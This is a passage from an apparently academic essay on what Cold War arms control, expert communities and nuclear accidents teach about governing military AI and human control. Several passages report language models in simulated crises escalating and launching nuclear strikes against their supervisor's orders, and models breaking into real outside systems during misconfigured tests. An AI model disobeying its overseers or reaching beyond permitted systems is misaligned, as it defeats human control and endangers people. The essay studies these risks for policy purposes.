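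Such a majority still did not win the argument in Congress. Haas observes that when experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the issue, and this is roughly what happened in August 1969. President Nixon had replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a system mainly for protecting missile silos, and a Senate amendment to stop it failed on a 50–50 vote. Scientists were not the only opponents, since people living near the planned Sentinel sites had by then protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. The close vote may have helped the treaty anyway, because it gave Nixon reason to think Congress might never pay for a larger system, which made limits on both sides more attractive.

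Benoît Pelopidas's charge that proliferation experts share biases raises the worry that experts may agree because they read the same books and depend on the same funders. Maas's lesson can still hold, because it concerns whether experts can bring about arms control, and mistaken experts can be persuasive too. But the charge weakens the case for listening to experts. The missile defence experts had some protection against shared error, since they had to answer capable opponents at home and sceptical scientists from the other side. Their claims about decoys and interceptors could also be checked with engineering tests, unlike forecasts of which country will want the bomb.

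The United States left the treaty in 2002, after President George W. Bush argued that it prevented a defence against states such as North Korea. By then the treaty had lasted thirty years, a fairly long time for an arms control treaty, and the Soviet Union, the other original party, no longer existed. In 2018 President Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences, which gives the experts' theory some support, though he may have wanted the weapons anyway.

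A more serious difficulty for Maas's claim that experts can curb the growth of existing arsenals is that the treaty held back defensive weapons while the number of warheads kept rising for more than a decade. The United States had begun putting several warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. It continued to do so after 1972, and the Soviet Union then did the same.

### Agreement, access and contact among AI experts

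To play a similar part, AI experts would need access to governments, regular contact with their counterparts in rival states, and broad agreement on what causes the danger. The American strategists of the 1960s had all three, though their agreement was incomplete.

Agreement on causes is probably the weakest of these. In Perry World House's 2025 collection on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, experts disagree about whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before such systems arrive or in the race to build them. They also disagree about whether these systems would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power, so a government that asked them what to limit would get several answers.

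Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose handling such disagreement through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. People agree on a practical measure and set aside their dispute about the reasons for it. This approach suits urgent problems where the underlying dispute cannot be resolved soon. In world politics, they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states with very different philosophies accepted. They apply the idea to AI researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more powerful future systems. They warn that if the two camps quarrel in public, policymakers may start treating them as a collection of interest groups.

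The proposal has a drawback under Haas's definition, because experts who agree on a rule but not on the reasons for it lack the shared causal beliefs that make their advice more than lobbying. Such a coalition can sign a statement calling for human control over weapons, but may split when a diplomat asks which systems the rule should cover. Still, if *The Purposes of Arms Control* is right, the ABM Treaty itself rested on agreement about a rule without agreement about the reasons for it. Stix and Maas cite the treaty as an example of a community with a high level of consensus on concrete policy goals. That description fits Adler's factions reasonably well, as long as the consensus concerns goals and not theory.

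Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, go further and call on AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control. They reason that diplomats cannot define or check for a dangerous capability without help from people who understand the systems. They name Pugwash as a model for bringing researchers and diplomats together, and cite a proposal that leading AI conferences should build consensus on policy, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. They also want AI researchers to study deterrence and strategic stability, which would help narrow the gap in expertise that the 2017 letter exposed.

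At least one idea in their paper resembles the argument about missile defence. They suggest that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, since a fully autonomous enemy force could be more dangerous than one under hostile human command. They also argue that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if states let language models guide their military decisions, because no one could verify that the models would not escalate. They cite simulations in which such models played national leaders. In experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024), all five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) got similar results with 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's orders.

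These results come from invented crises and models now well out of date, so they provide little evidence of how a current system would behave inside a real command. The method may be more useful for arms control than the results. Researchers in Washington and Beijing could run the same test on the same openly available model and compare results, which would give them a shared way to check validity without either side giving the other access to a military system.

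Some of the necessary contact exists. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began talks on AI and national security in 2019, and presidents Biden and Xi later affirmed human control over nuclear launch decisions. It is hard to know from outside whether the talks contributed to that statement. Uppsala University brought together about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and graduate students for a two-day research sprint on AI in April 2026. Meetings like this can train people to understand both fields, but they do not by themselves give anyone access to a defence minister.

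The United Nations has a more official body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Its 40 members come from many countries and serve as individuals, so it could help build the shared understanding of AI that governments lack. But its mandate covers only non-military AI, and the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The panel's findings on how reliable AI systems are could still help weapons negotiators, though it cannot recommend limits on weapons.

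### Can developers bind a state?

AI developers have a source of influence that Wiesner did not, because they can refuse to supply the product. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The letter changed one company's conduct within months, faster than Pugwash ever changed a government's. But the Pentagon found other suppliers and by 2026 was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

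The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a harder test, because the company itself set the terms. The government refused the limits Anthropic wanted on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and designated the company a supply-chain risk, while OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still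 stood in mid-November.

So far, a developer can withhold its own product but cannot stop a state from buying a competitor's. Its refusal matters most when no competitor offers a model of similar quality, and even then the state may punish the developer for refusing. A common position among the leading companies would be harder to get around, but each company would gain by abandoning it, and it would not bind developers in China.

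Developers' expertise may give them more lasting influence than their products do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Other experts can test this claim, and it would carry more weight if researchers at rival companies and outside the industry did so and agreed, because the Pentagon could not then dismiss it as one supplier's bargaining position.

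## Third lesson: accidents happen even with a human in control

If norms and experts lead to a treaty on military AI, its central rule will probably require humans to keep control over the use of force. Maas calls assurances of such control "largely inadequate", and his argument begins with Charles Perrow's theory of accidents.

### How small failures combine

Normal accident theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half the core melted.

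Perrow blamed the plant's interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one part's failure reaches the next with no slack or time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for a sick lecturer. A dam is tightly coupled, but it is simple enough that the cause of a break is usually plain. In a system with both properties, small faults can combine into something nobody recognises and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they are built into the system, though he expects them to be rare.

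Adding safeguards reduces the risk of an accident much less if a single event can disable them all. Suppose a weapon has three safeguards, and each fails once in a hundred times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. But if a single event, such as a fire, disables all three once in a thousand times, total failure is about a thousand times more likely. A fourth safeguard would hardly help if the same fire disabled it too.

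Safeguards can also create new ways to fail, because they add parts and encourage people to take risks. The rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had a backup. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the backup failed too, and that confidence in it had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

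Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites. Extra guards may share a weakness, leave the work to each other, or make managers overconfident. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported the first two effects but not the third. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied that such arguments do not rule out a benefit from more guards. Likewise, they do not rule out a benefit from having a human check a machine's decisions.

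### The nuclear near misses

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the US nuclear forces, where everyone involved had good reason to avoid an accident. He still found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a radar crew detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a training tape that simulated a missile attack. Each event was harmless, but together they looked like a real attack, and the crew reported one. Sagan did not think the military was incompetent. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying it had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

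At Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, one event defeated several safeguards at once. A B-52 bomber broke up in the air and released two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, uses a declassified review to reconstruct what happened to the bomb that came closest to exploding:

- An arming pin had to move sideways to come out, which should have prevented accidents, but the twisting aircraft pulled it free.
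- The fall then started the bomb's internal power, its pressure switches and timer operated, and its parachute opened.
- On hitting the ground, the bomb sent the signal to fire.
- The ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and prevented a nuclear explosion.

Parker Jones, a government weapons expert, later judged that three of the four safety devices had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). They failed together because a bomb falling from a broken aircraft behaves much like one dropped on purpose. The switch that held was not very reliable, since switches of that kind had operated by accident some 30 times.

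The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never activated the high-voltage battery. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the impact turned this bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts it needed to detonate.

Goldsboro offers some support for human control, because the safeguard that kept the first bomb from detonating was designed to stay in place until the crew deliberately released it. But the crew's means of control also added to the danger, because the pins were on cords so that the crew could pull them from the cockpit, and in the crash those cords pulled them out.

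### Why AI may be prone to such accidents

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) expected accidents of this kind because of four features of AI: opacity, speed, goals that compete with safety, and rivalry.

The opacity of neural networks makes it hard to tell whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an enemy's interference. It also makes near misses harder to learn from. After Goldsboro, engineers could take the bombs apart and see which switch had held, whereas the operators of a neural network may not know that it nearly failed. These systems also act so fast that an error can spread before anyone notices. Automatic monitors might catch it, but they add parts that can also fail unnoticed.

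Competing goals affect developers as well as armies. An engineer close to a deadline has a reason not to report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident secret to avoid revealing how its system works. Rivalry makes these problems worse, because an enemy supplies false data and forces faster decisions, and a government that fears falling behind may field a system it has barely tested. Maas also describes a possible "flash war", in which two sides' systems trigger each other, much as trading algorithms have done in stock market crashes.

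These reasons apply much more strongly to missile defence than to software that schedules repairs. Leveson and colleagues would also object to calling a whole field accident-prone, because engineers can choose how complex and tightly coupled each design is. Maas partly agrees, since he recommends making AI systems less opaque and less tightly coupled where possible. Rivalry is harder to remove through design, because an army that adds slack for safety may lose to one that does not.

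### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows that a human in control can still approve a machine's error. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide.

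Commanders then ordered launchers to stay on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this safeguard contributed to the next shooting. In April, radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot. Having more people involved had not provided an independent check. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for a missile.

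An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, thought this unfair because the crews had done what their training taught them. Maas borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator in this position, who takes the blame for a system he could not really control.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in a thousand, it would have raised about 41 false alarms, more than four for every real missile. An operator who knew those proportions would have had good reason to doubt an alarm, even without understanding the software.

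The board recommended more human control. It also noted that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had often performed poorly in exercises, so the Army could have prevented some of the trouble. By Perrow's strict definition, accidents caused by neglecting a known fault are not normal accidents. The Patriot cases are therefore better evidence that a nominal human check can fail than that such accidents are inevitable.

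### What meaningful human control requires

No treaty defines meaningful human control. In a 2015 primer, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the weapon, the target and the setting to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also proposed that operators should be properly trained on a tested weapon. The Patriot crews fell short of this standard, so supporters of meaningful human control can fairly say that the shootings show what happens without it.

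That defence makes the standard hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a person sits at the console, but not whether that person would overrule the machine in a crisis. Maas criticises assurances of human control, which a government can give sincerely without knowing how its operators will behave.

Maas argues that a human can stop an error from causing an accident only if they have enough time, understand enough of what the machine is doing, and are independent enough to disagree with it.

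Hawley says that defending against a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a human to take part directly. But an officer using AI to plan next week's supply routes has plenty of time. Maas accepts that a human can be a fairly effective safeguard where decisions are not urgent.

Insight requires information from outside the machine but, as the proportions in Iraq show, does not always require understanding the software. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with weak links to other units and sensors.

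Lack of independence often takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that organisations can reduce it through training, design and rules. Operators still find it hard to stay vigilant when alarms are rare. Hawley quotes a general who described the Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Distrust of machines can also cause deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown it climbing.

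The best-known case in favour of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre in September 1983. His computers showed five incoming American missiles. Petrov had only minutes to respond, but he reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warning.

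Petrov had a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first. His case shows that a human can stop a machine's error even under severe time pressure, so human control is useful. But one case doesn't show how often other officers would have done the same. A treaty that relies on a person to catch every machine error will fail, even though a person who catches half of them still prevents many deaths.

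### High reliability theory and the missing nuclear accident

Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control developed high reliability theory to explain why some organisations run dangerous systems for years with few accidents. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the theory's recommendations, including putting safety first, building in backups, letting the people closest to a danger respond to it, training constantly and learning from near misses.

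Sagan compared this theory with Perrow's and thought Perrow's fitted the nuclear record better. Leveson and colleagues criticise both. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert a landing. Both examples suggest that good organisations depend partly on slack, which an enemy will try to remove. Carrier crews also practise every day, whereas a missile defence crew may wait years for a real attack.

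The absence of any accidental nuclear detonation is some evidence against Perrow's view that nuclear weapons are among the systems most prone to accidents. About eighty years without one is good evidence that such accidents are not frequent, but weaker evidence about small risks. If the chance were 1 percent a year, there would still be about a 45 percent chance of getting through eighty years without a detonation. In the late 1960s, US officials set a much stricter limit of one in a million a year for the whole arsenal, and eighty years is too short to confirm that they met it.

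This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, observe that a clean record never rules out a future accident, and that analysts can often decide whether an accident was "normal" by where they draw the system's boundaries. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems to be complex partly because they had accidents. Silvast and Kelman still think designers should use the theory, because people keep building systems as if it were false. Maas's lesson is likewise useful as a warning about design, but it gives no way to estimate how many accidents to expect from a particular weapon.

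### Recent evidence from AI

Xu and colleagues' language models escalated simulated crises, and across 14,400 runs, stronger reasoning often increased the risk of catastrophic action. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games.

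AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* questions whether such results carry over to real crises, because governments have good reasons not to let a model decide on a launch. It gives more weight to the risk that AI could push humans towards war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. The simulations also leave out the human in control, who is the subject of Maas's argument. A better test of his claim would give officers advice from a model that is sometimes wrong, vary the time they have to decide, and count how often they reject the bad advice.

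Non-military cases can show that people trust machines too much even when they face no enemy or deadline. Kahn and colleagues describe how the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, which was not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Officials had plenty of time and evidence to doubt the software. US regulators linked drivers' foreseeable misuse of Tesla's driver-assistance software to at least 13 fatal crashes. We cannot tell from these cases how often trained soldiers would make similar mistakes.

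Tests of AI agents have gone wrong too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that misconfigured tests let the company's models break into real outside systems. Such incidents show that a boundary testers rely on can fail without their noticing, but they do not show how a weapon would behave in the field.

Evidence from real wars emerges slowly. In March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait, whose forces operate Patriot batteries. The crews survived. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* (2026) reported that week that neither government had explained the cause, and that some accounts blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet rather than a Patriot battery. Until investigators establish the cause, the incident provides little evidence about automation.

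### Rules beyond human control

A norm that required only human control could leave much of the accident risk in place. The existing pledges on nuclear weapons, for example, cover the decision to use them but not the software leaders rely on to determine whether an attack has begun. A human with full authority over a launch could therefore still act on a false warning. In a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways in which AI could make escalation more likely, whether it is used in or around nuclear forces or against them.

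States could instead limit particular uses. They might agree not to connect AI warnings directly to any weapon's firing controls, or to allow automatic fire against missiles except in airspace full of friendly or civilian aircraft. Such limits would reduce the harm from an error even if the operator missed it.

They could also slow some systems down by requiring a pause, or confirmation from a separate sensor, before an attack. But a defence that waits may miss an incoming missile, so an army is unlikely to accept that risk if it expects its rival to keep the faster system. A reciprocal agreement could help, though it would be as hard to verify as any other limit on software.

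Channels for reporting incidents would help when prevention fails. American weapons engineers warned in 1959 that other countries might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for the start of a war. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. To use it well, a government would have to recognise quickly that its own system had caused an incident, then convince its rival that the attack was a mistake. Opaque software would make both harder, so the two sides would need to agree in advance what records to keep and what evidence to share.
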